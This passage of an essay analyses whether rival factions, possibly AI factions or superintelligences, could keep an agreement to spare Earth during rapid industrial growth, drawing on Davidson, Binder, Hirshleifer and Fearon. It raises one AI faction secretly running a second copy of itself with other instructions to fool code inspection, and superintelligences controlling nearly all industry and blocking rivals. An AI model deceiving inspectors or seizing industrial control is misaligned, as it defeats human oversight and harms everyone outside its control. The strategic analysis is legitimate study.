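To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain. In the table, a cheater gains two points, getting 53 instead of 51. If the other side has an even chance of noticing, the penalty has to be more than four points (own calculation). Somebody also has to be able to impose it. With only two factions, the victim has to punish a rival that has just become stronger. If there are five equal factions and one gains 5% by cheating, the other four would have nearly four times its capacity, provided they acted together.

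Rivals also have to notice cheating in time. Suppose the honest faction has stopped growing while the cheater secretly keeps doubling. The table shows how long the cheater takes to gain a given lead (own calculations).

| Doubling time | 1% lead | 5% lead | 50% lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 5 days | 26 days | 7 months |
| A month | 10 hours | 2 days | 18 days |
| A week | 2.4 hours | 12 hours | 4 days |
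| A day | 21 minutes | 1.7 hours | 14 hours |

Rivals would have to spot the cheating, agree on a response and carry it out within these times. If doubling times shorten as much as Forethought expects, inspections that work well at first could later become useless. With daily doubling, a cheater could gain 1% in little more than the 17 minutes light takes to cross Earth's orbit. An agreement that spans the solar system would then need monitors and weapons close to every large factory, with authority to act on their own.

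Some ways of using Earth would be easy to spot. To exceed a limit of 100 TW by 5%, a faction that relied on solar power would have to cover another 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Greece (own calculation). Satellites could find that within a day. Underground fusion plants would be harder to see, though they would still have to release their heat somewhere. It would be harder still to detect a faction that kept to the limit while secretly finishing designs and stockpiling parts for a sudden burst of growth beyond it.

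Finally, each side has to believe the other will keep its promise even when it could gain by breaking it. Davidson suggests that countries might use AI to make commitments they couldn't later escape. Two AI factions might manage this better than two governments if each could inspect the other's code. But each would have to know that the code it inspected was the code actually controlling the other faction, and that no second copy existed elsewhere with different instructions.

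### Why restraint may break down

Binder thinks it would be very hard to stop an industrial explosion by agreement. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base, and it could use that base to build weapons without needing workers or many soldiers. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from building or importing robots. Binder concludes that some country would allow them, because the temptation would never fade: any country that did so would be far richer within a few years.

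The more parties an agreement has, the more likely it is that at least one will break it. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 4% with two parties, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty (own calculations). A few superintelligences that controlled nearly all industry could avoid much of this problem, especially if they could stop new rivals from appearing.

Sparing Earth is also a much smaller sacrifice than the robot ban in Binder's example. A country that bans robots falls further behind every year, but a faction that limits its industry on Earth can keep growing in space. Once industry in space is growing well, a rival may gain almost nothing by cheating. Binder's argument is most worrying before then, while Earth is the only place to grow.

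Factions might also hold back because they fear being squeezed out next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the remaining 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. After seven rounds only two people would be left (own calculation). Anyone who expected this might prefer a rule that nobody gets squeezed out, even if they would win the first round.

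Davidson sees several ways this restraint could fail. Some groups take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology might convince the winners that they won't turn on each other, or a government might have the power to stop part of its own country from breaking away. The argument also doesn't apply when there are only two factions, because the winner would have no other faction to fear.

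Fighting uses up resources and is risky, which gives both sides a reason to settle. In the ratio version of Hirshleifer's contest, each of two equal sides spends a share m/4 of the prize on trying to win it. Together they waste half the prize when m is 1 and all of it when m is 2, the highest value for which this solution works (own calculations from his formula). Earth is worth almost nothing by comparison, so if two factions could agree not to waste half the solar system on fighting each other, it should be easy for them to agree to leave Earth alone too.

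Hirshleifer found that peace without any agreement is fragile. If the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' strength, even a tiny force wins everything against an unarmed rival, so both sides have a reason to build one. If it depends on the difference in strength, the first bit of effort brings only a small gain, and both sides may stay unarmed, but only if the prize is small enough. In his example, two sides stay at peace and share the prize when each values it at 100. If one of them values it at 400, that side arms and the other gives up, keeping about 7% of the prize. A prize as large as the solar system makes unarmed peace unlikely.

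In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rivals fight when both could do better by making a deal. Suppose two factions each have an even chance of winning a war over something worth 100 points, and each would lose 5 points by fighting. Each expects 45 points from war, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them between 45 and 55. Such a deal exists even if the winner of the war would take everything.

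One of Fearon's explanations is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength. If both factions believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each will demand at least 55 points, and there aren't enough points to satisfy both. Telling the truth wouldn't help, because a weak faction that was bluffing would make the same claims. Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, but that is less of a problem here because the solar system is easy to split.

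His other main explanation is that a side may be unable to promise not to use its future strength. Suppose one faction agrees to spare Earth and falls a month behind, while its rival promises to keep dividing everything equally. If m is 20, the restrained faction's chance of winning a war drops from 50% to 24%. The rival can then demand a new deal that leaves the restrained faction with 19 to 29 points. Fighting immediately is worth 45 points, so the faction would rather go to war than accept the delay. If m is 2, it can expect around 47 points after the delay, so accepting the delay is better (own calculations). The danger is greatest when one faction has to restrain itself first and trust the other to follow. If both cut back in steps small enough that neither could profit by stopping after any one of them, neither has to rely on the other's promises for long.
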